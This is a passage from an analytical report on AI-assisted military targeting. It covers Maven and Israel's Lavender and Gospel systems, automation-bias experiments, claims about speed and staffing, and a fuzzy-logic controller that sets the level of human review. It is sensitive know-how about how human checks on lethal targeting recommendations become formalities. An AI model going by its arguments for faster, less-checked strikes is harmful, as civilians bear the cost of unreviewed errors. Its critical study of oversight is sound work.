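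AI has taken over some of the work. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* says service members now use Maven and another tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment around a target. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection". Software may well map schools and clinics faster than the old teams did. But the Army stopped funding a database that would have recorded civilian harm in a standard form from October 2025. Without such records, the Pentagon will struggle to check whether the software's assessments are accurate.

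Outside monitors could supply some of the missing data. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon accepted that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025. Almost all died in two attacks in Yemen, one on a port and the other on a detention centre. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) compares the official figures with Airwars' own. The Pentagon counted 80 dead at the port and Airwars at least 84, which is close agreement for two separate counts. They differ far more on the number of incidents. Airwars documented at least 30 in the Yemen campaign, with at least 224 civilians killed, while the Pentagon accepted three.

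In August 2026, the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

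## How people approve machine recommendations

The Pentagon cut civilian-harm staff whose job was to question proposed strikes, so more now depends on the officer who accepts or rejects a recommendation on a screen. Whether that officer's approval is a real decision or a formality depends on the screen, the officer and the officer's orders.

### What the approver sees

Suppose that during the river battle, software marks a vehicle at a farm as a fuel lorry. The screen shows a map, a picture with a box round the vehicle, a confidence score of 0.91 and the rocket battery that could hit it. Two buttons below are labelled "accept" and "reject".

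The screen may not show that the software's next-best label was "milk lorry", that the image is nine hours old, or that analysts rejected four of the last ten lorries marked in this district. It cannot show information that nobody entered, such as a farmer's phone call to the local police.

The approver can check some of this. Opening the original picture takes seconds, but another drone flight over the farm might take an hour. The approver's background also matters. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson explains that much of Drew Cukor's fight at Project Maven was to get AI past the intelligence branch and straight to operations staff. Operations staff can act on the recommendations, but they may have had less practice than an image analyst at telling one lorry from another.

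Refusing a recommendation is usually harder than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, whereas an officer who rejects a lorry as a target may have to type a reason, order another image and explain to a superior why the battery is idle. Somebody may bring up the refusal at the next briefing if the lorry was carrying fuel, but the staff may never find out if the battery destroys a lorry that was carrying milk.

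According to GZERO Media, Manson's artillery targeter was sceptical of the system at first but was won over, and ended up clicking "accept" on one target after another with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and nobody has published how many of those targets were correct. If nearly all were, accepting them this way may have done no harm, but the targeter had no good way of knowing whether they were correct.

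### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike would have been making an error of omission.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

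Whether an approver should give way depends on who is more often right. Suppose there are two possible labels, a person picks the right one with probability h, the software does so with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is

m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)),

which is above one half whenever m is greater than h. If the person is right 77 per cent of the time and the software 90 per cent, the software wins about 73 per cent of the disagreements, and a person who never gave way would do worse than one who always did. If the software is only guessing and the person is right 72 per cent of the time, the software wins 28 per cent. So a high rate of acceptance is not a fault in itself. The trouble is that an approver seldom knows either number.

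### The aircraft experiments

The largest study of this kind is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft.

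After answering, most participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the survey described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on its advice most. They changed their answers 25 per cent of the time after receiving it, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most.

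In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results cover AI advice on the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
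| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Algorithm aversion", share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. How thoroughly the adviser had been tested hardly affected the young members of the public.

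The 3.9 per cent understates the problem because it includes rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about one cadet in twelve followed it. The cadets were also far better at the task than the public, whose practice score was about what guessing would give, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI. However, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's training helps, but they cannot prove it, and West Point's selection of students may also explain some of the gap.

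The figures for algorithm aversion probably overstate how often cadets rejected good advice, which they seem to put at nearly half of all rounds. Kahn and colleagues describe looking for cases in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But they count 516 rounds, which is close to the expected total for all rounds with AI advice on the easier aircraft (236 cadets with five aircraft each, and advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, gives roughly 520). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had no reason to change anything. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

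### When people cannot check

In other experiments, people have deferred to the machine much more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in simulated drone strikes. Each participant saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, which had warned that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed with the answer at random.

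Participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy was 72 per cent before they heard from the robot and fell to 54 per cent in the cases where it disagreed. They could not look at the evidence again and never learned whether they had been right.

The 58 per cent is a share of disagreements only, so it cannot be compared directly with the West Point figures. The robot experiment was also not meant to imitate real targeting. But its participants could not verify the pictures they judged, while people in the West Point study could verify the aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants who gave way to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. An approver who sees a label and a score without the underlying image is closer to the position of the participants in the robot experiment.

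Advice can also shift judgements about what matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

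One could read this as open-mindedness, and without a group that answered three times with no advice, it is hard to say how much effect the advice had. It is still uncomfortable for a targeting staff, because software that puts "civilian risk acceptable" beside a target may influence the one part of the decision that the officer was there to make. It may also change how the officer feels about the decision afterwards. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), working with an AI affected participants' decisions and lowered the responsibility they reported. Its preprint describes the participants as cadets playing drone operators, who had to weigh an attack against the risk of collateral damage.

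### From a survey to a targeting cell

Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but they tested cadets, who are not yet officers. The best recent study of experienced officers, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), measured trust. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical uses of AI in a large war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most civilian deaths. These officers seem careful, but the survey did not test whether they would follow a wrong recommendation.

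Members of a targeting cell work under different conditions from the cadets in the aircraft survey, and the differences could make their reliance on machine recommendations better or worse. They work with colleagues and a lawyer, and usually have more than ten seconds to decide. They have trained for the work and know that a mistake can kill people, whereas the cadets took a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit.

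On the other hand, the survey made people commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An approval screen shows the recommendation first, so the officer may never form a separate view. The survey's advice was also wrong about half the time. A system in daily use might be wrong one time in fifty, and it is harder to stay alert for mistakes that rare. Finally, participants only had to identify an aircraft, not consider whether anyone lived next to it.

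The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a real cell would approve a wrong target. Their comparisons are more useful, particularly the finding that people with more training and a way to check were harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the test with non-commissioned officers, officers later in their careers, and teams.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known accounts of people approving machine recommendations in wartime come from the war in Gaza, which was not a conventional war between armies. Hamas fighters lived among civilians, and much of the targeting was aimed at individuals, often at home. Deciding from surveillance data whether a person belongs to an armed group is very different from recognising a tank or a fuel depot.

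The Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published most of what is known about the Gospel and Lavender systems, relying heavily on anonymous Israeli military sources. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of the reports, Gospel recommended buildings to attack and Lavender marked people. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, then scored Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely each was to be a militant. Lavender's list held 37,000 names at its peak, according to testimony to the Guardian reported in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*.

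Intelligence staff reportedly checked samples of Lavender's list for the first two weeks, found that 90 per cent of the names were correct, and then stopped checking. After that, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why a person had been listed, according to +972's investigation, quoted in Longreads (2024). One source described staff as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. According to +972's sources, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant on the list, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

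If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The sample gave a rough estimate of that total but could not show which names were wrong. In the 20-second check, an officer would have found a woman marked by mistake but not a man with only a loose connection to Hamas, so even a perfectly attentive officer would have missed most of the errors.

Accounts of Gospel describe a similar routine, in which staff went through a checklist for each building. One source recalled that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. The Israeli military told reporters that Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called the system unproven.

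The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also reject the description of Lavender. In a June 2024 statement, the IDF said that both systems are tools that help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. A spokesman quoted by Space War said Lavender was a database, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that directives require every analyst to do an independent analysis. Two Israeli academics cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) call the tools only a very preliminary part of the process. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the early reports that decisions took seconds were probably incorrect. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

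These accounts can be partly reconciled. A directive may require independent analysis while an officer with a long queue spends 20 seconds on it, and later reviewers may have added checks that +972's sources never saw. Senior officers also debated whether AI recommendations were getting enough scrutiny, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post's investigation. Human Rights Watch, a strong critic of the tools, acknowledged in a release titled *Gaza* that it could not document how far the military combined them with other intelligence. The 20-second figure should therefore be treated as testimony about some officers in the first weeks of the war, not as an established average.

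An army fighting another army would have different targets, probably better-defined, but it could still make the same procedural mistakes. For instance, it could stop taking samples after one good result, or give its officers a check that cannot detect the likely errors.

### How approval becomes a formality

An approver who sees only the machine's own evidence is not an independent check. Suppose software marks 1,000 vehicles and 50 of the marks are wrong. An officer with fresh images might catch 40 of the errors, while one who sees only the labels, the scores and the images that led to the errors might catch five. A second officer at the same screen would help very little. The Minab reviewers had a similar problem because they all relied on one record, but here a machine produces the shared mistake.

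Earlier stages of the process also limit what people can notice later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that a model's biases would narrow the intelligence that reaches analysts, and found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender while it was in use. People may also adopt the machine's mistakes. In experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An analyst who has worked with one detector for a year may therefore be a poor choice to audit it.

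Rare errors cause a different problem, because officers will probably check less carefully after a long run of correct recommendations. At an error rate of 1 per cent, an officer has about a one in three chance of meeting no mistakes in the first 100 recommendations. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

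Better software can improve the results even if approvers check its recommendations less carefully. If a tool is wrong 20 per cent of the time and approvers catch three quarters of its mistakes, 5 mistakes slip through in every 100 recommendations. If a better tool is wrong 4 per cent of the time and approvers catch nothing, only 4 slip through. But the approvers then contribute nothing, and nobody will notice if the enemy changes its camouflage and the error rate rises from 4 per cent to 15.

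Pressure to produce more targets can remove a check that people are able and willing to make. Before October 2023, according to the Guardian's sources, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off. Afterwards, one source recalled, superiors shouted at staff to "bring us more targets". An officer in that position knows the consequences of refusing a target. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, which should make officers reluctant to approve a doubtful strike, but only if someone will find out about the harm.

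The approver is still blamed for mistakes. *Who is controlling whom*, a study of AI in security decisions, warns that people who oversee an unpredictable system risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for its errors. An organisation might find this convenient, because it can always blame the person who gave the approval.

### People make mistakes too

Supporters of these systems can fairly argue that they should be compared with the human judgement they replace, which also fails. The crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct identification, and people kept the Minab school on a target list for years. One of the Guardian's sources trusted Lavender more than a grieving colleague, because everyone there had lost people on 7 October and "the machine did it coldly".

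A machine feels no grief, which is a real advantage in judging whether a phone belongs to a militant. This doesn't help with the error rate or the number of civilian deaths to accept, because people chose those in the same weeks, presumably while grieving. The machine can apply those limits very consistently even if people set them in anger.

The cadets are the best evidence for the rest of the reply. They knew more about AI than the public, were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people, and made fewer mistakes by following it. If training produced even part of that difference, it is worth giving to everyone who approves targets. The training would also have to cover recognising targets, since an officer who understands neural networks but cannot recognise a milk lorry still depends on the machine's label.

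Training helps less where policy requires staff to accept the machine's recommendations. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the senior officers who wrote the procedures, not from automation bias. That fits the reports that staff treated Lavender's list as an order. An officer in that position could understand AI's limits well, doubt a recommendation, and still have no one to report the doubt to.

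## Whether speed and data volume justify delegation

Commanders who want officers to approve targets quickly usually explain that the enemy won't wait and that data arrives too fast for a slower process. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, made a strong version of this case at a company event reported by Newsmax. He said that a system which cuts the time between detecting and destroying a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

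1. Targets appear and change faster than the planning cycle can deal with them.
2. Sensors and reports produce more data than analysts can read.
3. Machines can do the steps of the cycle faster than people, and no worse.
4. Armed forces should therefore delegate those steps to machines.

All three premises are at least partly true. But the conclusion also assumes that the steps in question are the main thing delaying the strikes, and often the limit is something else, such as a shortage of aircraft.

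### Targets that cannot wait

By definition, planners know about a deliberate target in advance, so they have time to plan a strike on the fuel depot from the river battle, but the depot's importance can change quickly. Staff close the prioritised target list 36 hours before the flying day begins. If the depot becomes urgent an hour after the list closes, it normally has to go on the next day's list, and aircraft will strike it 59 to 83 hours later.

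General Franks's long waits in 2003 were delays of this kind, and the automated allocation that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose would shorten such delays. The case for delegation is strong here because people have already checked the depot's file and the software only has to reassign aircraft.

Other targets can move before aircraft reach them. *The Iraqi File*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that it once took several hours to process intelligence on an Iraqi Scud missile launcher, pass it on and get aircraft into the air, and that the launcher had always gone by then. Before the 2003 invasion, the air commander's staff rehearsed the whole hunt three or four times, and Iraq launched no Scuds during the war.

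Time-sensitive and other dynamic targets were a small part of the 2003 air campaign in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the first 30 days, lists 156 missions against "time-sensitive" targets, such as Iraqi leaders, and 686 against other dynamic targets. Together they averaged 28 missions a day, in a campaign that flew nearly 1,400 sorties a day.

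However, most of the other strikes did not follow a fixed list either. Air Force Magazine (2003) reports that about 78 per cent of the air effort went to supporting ground forces. Much of that support involves sending aircraft to an assigned area to attack enemy forces that the crews or nearby troops find. An air force can therefore schedule aircraft three days ahead without knowing all their targets, which makes the 72-hour cycle less restrictive than it sounds.

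Speed matters more against an army of similar strength, because its guns fire back and then move. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing at which Ukraine was cited as a case where AI had cut decisions from hours to minutes. That speed is worth pursuing against a gun that will move in ten minutes, but this is dynamic targeting. Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence for speeding up deliberate targeting of a depot or a bridge.

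### The campaign against Islamic State

Deliberate targeting was also too slow in the war against Islamic State, a different kind of war in which the US-led coalition still used the standard targeting cycle. For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting*, Beckett (2020) interviewed five US officers who had seen the process first-hand. Four called it unresponsive. One recalled waiting weeks for Central Command to approve the choice of weapons.

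Beckett found three main causes of delay: too few people to process the intelligence, too few surveillance aircraft, and repeated vetting. AI could clearly help process the intelligence. It could also get more out of each surveillance aircraft, as Beckett hopes, but the interviews suggest that the number of aircraft mattered a lot. Officers working on Syria complained of a shortage, while those working on Iraq during the battle for Mosul, which had priority, did not. Generals sometimes had to settle who got the drones, and Hellfire missiles had to be rationed.

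Targets were vetted repeatedly because of how the process was organised. They passed through at least seven bodies, several of which repeated the same intelligence review, weaponeering and estimate of civilian harm. The staff eventually invented a procedure called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours. They achieved most of what supporters of automation promise by changing who had to approve a target.

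Beckett suggests that automatic target recognition might speed up vetting or even abolish it. Removing six duplicate checks is reasonable if the seventh is good. Abolishing vetting is much harder to defend after the Minab strike, where an outdated record passed several reviews. Five interviews can identify causes of delay, but not how many hours each cause added.

### More data than anyone can read

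The claim about data volume is true. Beckett cites General Stanley McChrystal's recollection of a four-foot mound of unexamined intelligence in a Baghdad supply closet. Such material will go unread unless a machine does the first reading.

The volume of data justifies delegating the search, but not the decision to accept what the search finds, because by then the volume is much smaller. Analysts fall behind only if the headquarters keeps adding sensors or lowering the confidence threshold without adding analysts.

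Planners also lack data that others have not shared with them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle to faster air planning is access to information about a force's own aircraft, crews and weapons. For example, if a ship reports that half its missile launch cells are out of order, planners need to know which types of Tomahawk are in the working ones. That information exists somewhere, often in one unit's spreadsheet, but the people who keep such files worry that outsiders will misunderstand the data or find mistakes.

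A Pentagon review highlighted this problem twenty years ago. Since then, the US military has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units, but has made little progress in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilots' qualifications. Faster analysis does not help if the software cannot open the files that hold this data.

AI tools also depend on limited computing power. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that peak daily use of Maven's language models rose about 45-fold during the Iran campaign, to roughly 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that the models process. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the biggest fear was no longer the adversary but whether the supply of computing power could keep up.

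### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence that machines make targeting faster comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. The Corps reached this level in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets.

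The hundredfold saving may be overstated, because the two groups may not have been doing the same job. The U.S. Air Force's summary counts 1,966 people in the air operations centre on 21 March 2003. If these are roughly the 2,000 in the comparison, most of them were doing work other than handling urgent targets, such as scheduling tankers, managing about 1,200 airspace restrictions a day and writing the daily orders for 1,800 aircraft. If 100 of them handled urgent targets, the saving would be fivefold. Only about 43 per cent of the centre's staff had formal training for the work, so better training alone might have reduced the number of people needed.

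The 20 people in the cell also depended on people outside it. At least 21 companies helped to develop the software, and they revised it every 90 days. This arrangement is still worthwhile if one development team can support many headquarters, but the figure of 20 leaves out the developers' labour.

A more serious gap is that the Corps's commander judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a cell can match another's efficiency while choosing more wrong targets. Practice targets on a firing range also have no civilians living nearby. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later describe the result as 20 people doing in 2022 the targeting work that needed 2,000 in 2003, which is a broader claim than matching one cell's performance in exercises.

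Some of the saving is easy to believe, though. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Stanley said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Copying coordinates between screens doesn't involve much judgement, so a machine can take over that work with little loss.

### A thousand decisions an hour

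Probasco also reports that Army leaders' goal for Maven is for firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, which can include decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. A cell of 20 people would have 72,000 seconds of combined working time each hour, or an average of 72 seconds per decision.

| How the 20 people divide 1,000 decisions | Time available |
|---|---|
| One person sees each decision | 72 seconds |
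| Two people see each decision | 36 seconds per person |
| One of the 20, a lawyer, sees every decision | 3.6 seconds for the lawyer |
| They dismiss 900 in 20 seconds each, and one person studies each of the rest | 9 minutes for each of the remaining 100 |

The first three are too short for anyone to check much more than the label. Even 72 seconds is only about three and a half times the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, and it is available only if nobody takes a break or is interrupted.

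Dismissing some targets quickly makes the goal more realistic. A hasty dismissal may let a rocket launcher escape, but it will not cause a mistaken strike on civilians. Nine minutes is enough time to open the images and check what is nearby, but not to order another drone flight. The cell would need 167 people to give each of the 1,000 decisions an hour ten minutes of one person's time.

The goal applies to firing units in general, so more than 20 people might share the work, but the units would still need enough weapons. If one decision in ten led to a strike and the pace lasted all day, the force would strike 2,400 targets. NATO used about 1.3 weapons per target in Libya in 2011, according to CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*. At that rate, the force would need more than 3,000 weapons a day.

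### How the bottleneck moves

In *Analyzing the Air Operations Center (AOC) Air Tasking Order (ATO) Process* (2005), US Air Force majors Conner, Lambertson and Roberson studied the air tasking cycle as a production process. They built a timeline for a war with 600 sorties a day and looked for the steps where work piled up. They stress that the durations are notional. In the table below, the first column of hours gives their durations, with steps grouped together, and the other two show invented improvements from software.

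| Step | Hours in 2005 | With faster nominations | With faster planning and orders too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nominating targets and merging the lists | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Review, approval and handover of the list | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Attack plan | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Orders | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Squadrons' preparation | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 56 | 34 |

Software has cut the cycle by more than half without shortening the reviews or the squadrons' preparation. Those two steps took a third of the original cycle and now take 24 of the remaining 34 hours. A commander who wants to go faster still will now look at the reviews first, although the reviewers are working no more slowly than before.

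The timeline gives lawyers one hour to review the whole draft list. With 300 targets, a single lawyer would have 12 seconds for each. That may be acceptable if lawyers have already examined every file during validation. But if faster software doubles the number of nominations and the review still lasts an hour, the lawyer would have only six seconds per target.

Conner and colleagues found that the legal review and the two meetings after it largely repeated each other, and proposed replacing all three with one. As in the war against Islamic State, a headquarters could save hours by cutting duplication before buying software.

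They also found that two teams, one drafting the attack plan and the other producing the orders, needed twice their allotted staff at busy times because the orders for five days overlap. A delay in one document held up those that followed. Automating order production would help and would take few decisions away from people.

A shorter cycle does not necessarily mean more strikes. Suppose that in one day a headquarters can complete 150 target files, review 400 for legality, plan 300 strikes and fly 350. It can strike only 150 targets, because it has no more completed files. If software raises the number of files to 1,500, strikes double to 300, where planning becomes the limit. If software then speeds up planning as well, strikes rise only to 350, because there are no more aircraft. The lawyers, who can review 400 files a day, now receive 1,500.

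Artillery has a similar problem with shells. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that Maven has sped up Army targeting so much that batteries will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. They propose using AI to plan resupply, but the shells must still be made and driven to the guns.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The war with Iran gives the best public record of how fast a force with these tools strikes. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 300 to 500 a day after day 10. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, put the total at nearly 2,000 in less than 100 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives more than 5,000 for the first ten days. The Pentagon's total was 13,000 in 38 days.

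| Period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 100 hours | 1,000 | 320 |
| From then to day 10 | 3,000 | 510 |
| Days 11 to 38 | 8,000 | 290 |

The first day was the fastest, and it was also the day planners had the most time to prepare for. US forces worked through a target list that Central Command had kept for years, which included the school in Minab. The first day therefore shows what a force can do with a long list and plenty of missiles ready to fire. It is weak evidence that anyone had to find and approve 1,000 targets in a day.

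CSIS gives several reasons for the slower pace afterwards. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. Central Command was probably also saving its long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each, until it had weakened Iran's air defences enough for aircraft to drop bombs costing under $100,000. The original target list was probably running out too, and new targets took time to identify, validate and plan.

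The last reason supports the case for speed, because faster target development might have kept the number of strikes up. But Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, more than ten times the usual number of strikes. Either this processing left most of target development undone, or something else limited the number of strikes.

Weapon stocks were certainly falling. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that US forces fired 850 Tomahawks in the first month, compared with 288 in the whole of the 1991 Gulf War. The 850 were probably about half of those available in the region. RUSI warned that stocks of some long-range precision weapons were close to exhaustion. Cutting approval time from ten minutes to ten seconds does not help a force that is waiting for missiles.

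The coalition struck at a similar tempo in 2003. It attacked about 1,400 aim points in its opening strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special*, and nearly 20,000 in 30 days. An aim point is a single spot to hit, and one target may have several. Assuming two aim points per target, the 2003 campaign averaged about 330 targets a day, almost the same as the Iran campaign's 340. The two campaigns had different aircraft and enemies, but the comparison suggests that AI may have reduced the staff needed more than it increased the number of strikes.

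### More targets and more effect

RUSI found that Iran's missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 per cent from their peak. This is the strongest evidence in the campaign for striking fast, because destroying a launcher early prevents it from firing later. The strikes were probably not the only cause. CSIS says that Iran's chain of command may also have broken down after attacks on its leaders, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles.

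By the end of the third week of the campaign, the United States and Israel had struck well over 15,000 targets. Iran was still damaging energy facilities in the Gulf, and its officials showed few signs of wanting a ceasefire. The number of targets struck is therefore a poor measure of how close a campaign is to its goal.

Extra strikes also tend to be worth less than earlier ones. A staff that ranks its targets sensibly will strike the most valuable first, so when software lets it strike twice as many, the additional targets come from lower on the list, though the civilians near them are at just as much risk.

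### Where the saved time goes

Suppose a staff has 80 working hours a day and spends two hours on each target, so it handles 40. Two per cent of the targets it approves are wrong. Software then cuts the time per target to one hour, with the same error rate. The staff can now handle 80 targets a day, or keep to 40 and use the hour saved on each target to check it again. Assume the second check catches half the errors.

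| Use of the time | Targets per day | Wrong targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 40 | 0.8 |
| More strikes | 80 | 1.6 |
| More checking | 40 | 0.4 |

A machine that is exactly as accurate as people can double the number of mistakes if it doubles the number of strikes. A commander might accept this if the extra strikes shortened the war and saved more lives than they took. But if the force has only enough aircraft for 40 strikes, the second check doesn't reduce the number it can carry out, and there is no good reason to skip it.

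In their study of ammunition planning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staff could use the time saved by software to respond faster or to spend longer reviewing plans and exploring alternatives. They also warn that leaders may see how fast the software is and underestimate the people and time that difficult judgements still need.

Commanders face several pressures to strike more. Speed is easy to measure, and a retired targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute lists time as the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting. The number of targets struck also makes a good headline. At a press conference on the tenth day in March, a US official promised the most intense day yet. Officials cannot announce how many schools careful review has saved, because there is little to count when a strike does not happen.

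Fear of the enemy has a similar effect. A commander who decides faster usually has an advantage, and one whose troops are under fire has good reason to hurry. Speed matters much less against a fixed depot, but a headquarters that has learned to target launchers quickly may apply the same habits to every target. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that as AI tools become normal, forces risk sacrificing human consideration for the sake of speed.

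The law does little to slow commanders down, because it requires feasible precautions but sets no minimum time for a decision. Gary Corn, a former senior lawyer for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question is how fast a military chooses to "run with scissors", and that the current approach is to sprint.

Staff cuts made before a war can leave too little time to check targets during it. Supporters promote these systems partly because the systems need fewer people, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect headquarters to move the spare staff to other work. In the example above, a headquarters that gave up half its staff would have 40 working hours a day. It could still handle 40 targets, but it would lose the second hour it had for checking each one.

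## Safeguards and rules meant to keep people in charge

Commanders won't always use the time software saves to do more checking, so armed forces need safeguards that still work when the staff is small and in a hurry. The Minab school strike is a useful test of such safeguards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the unpublished inquiry, lists four failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. A safeguard against one of these may not prevent the others.

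### A controller that decides when people must check

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, researchers at the US Army War College, propose software that would determine how much human checking each target needs. They address a bottleneck in dynamic targeting. AI may mark thousands of possible targets within minutes, and if an analyst has to re-inspect every one, most will wait in a queue while the enemy fires or moves.

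Their controller takes two scores from 0 to 100, the AI's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which is set with a knob on the screen. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories, so a tiny change in a score does not abruptly change the result. A confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high", and a risk tolerance of 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate".

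Nine rules, one for each pair of categories, set the level of human involvement. With these two inputs, four rules apply at once, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The programmer gives each rule a value of 0 for minimum oversight, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The last three values below are illustrative.

| AI confidence | Commander's risk tolerance | Weight | Oversight value |
|---|---|---|---|
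| Moderate | Moderate | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moderate | Low | 0.25 | 1 |
| High | Low | 0.25 | 0.5 |

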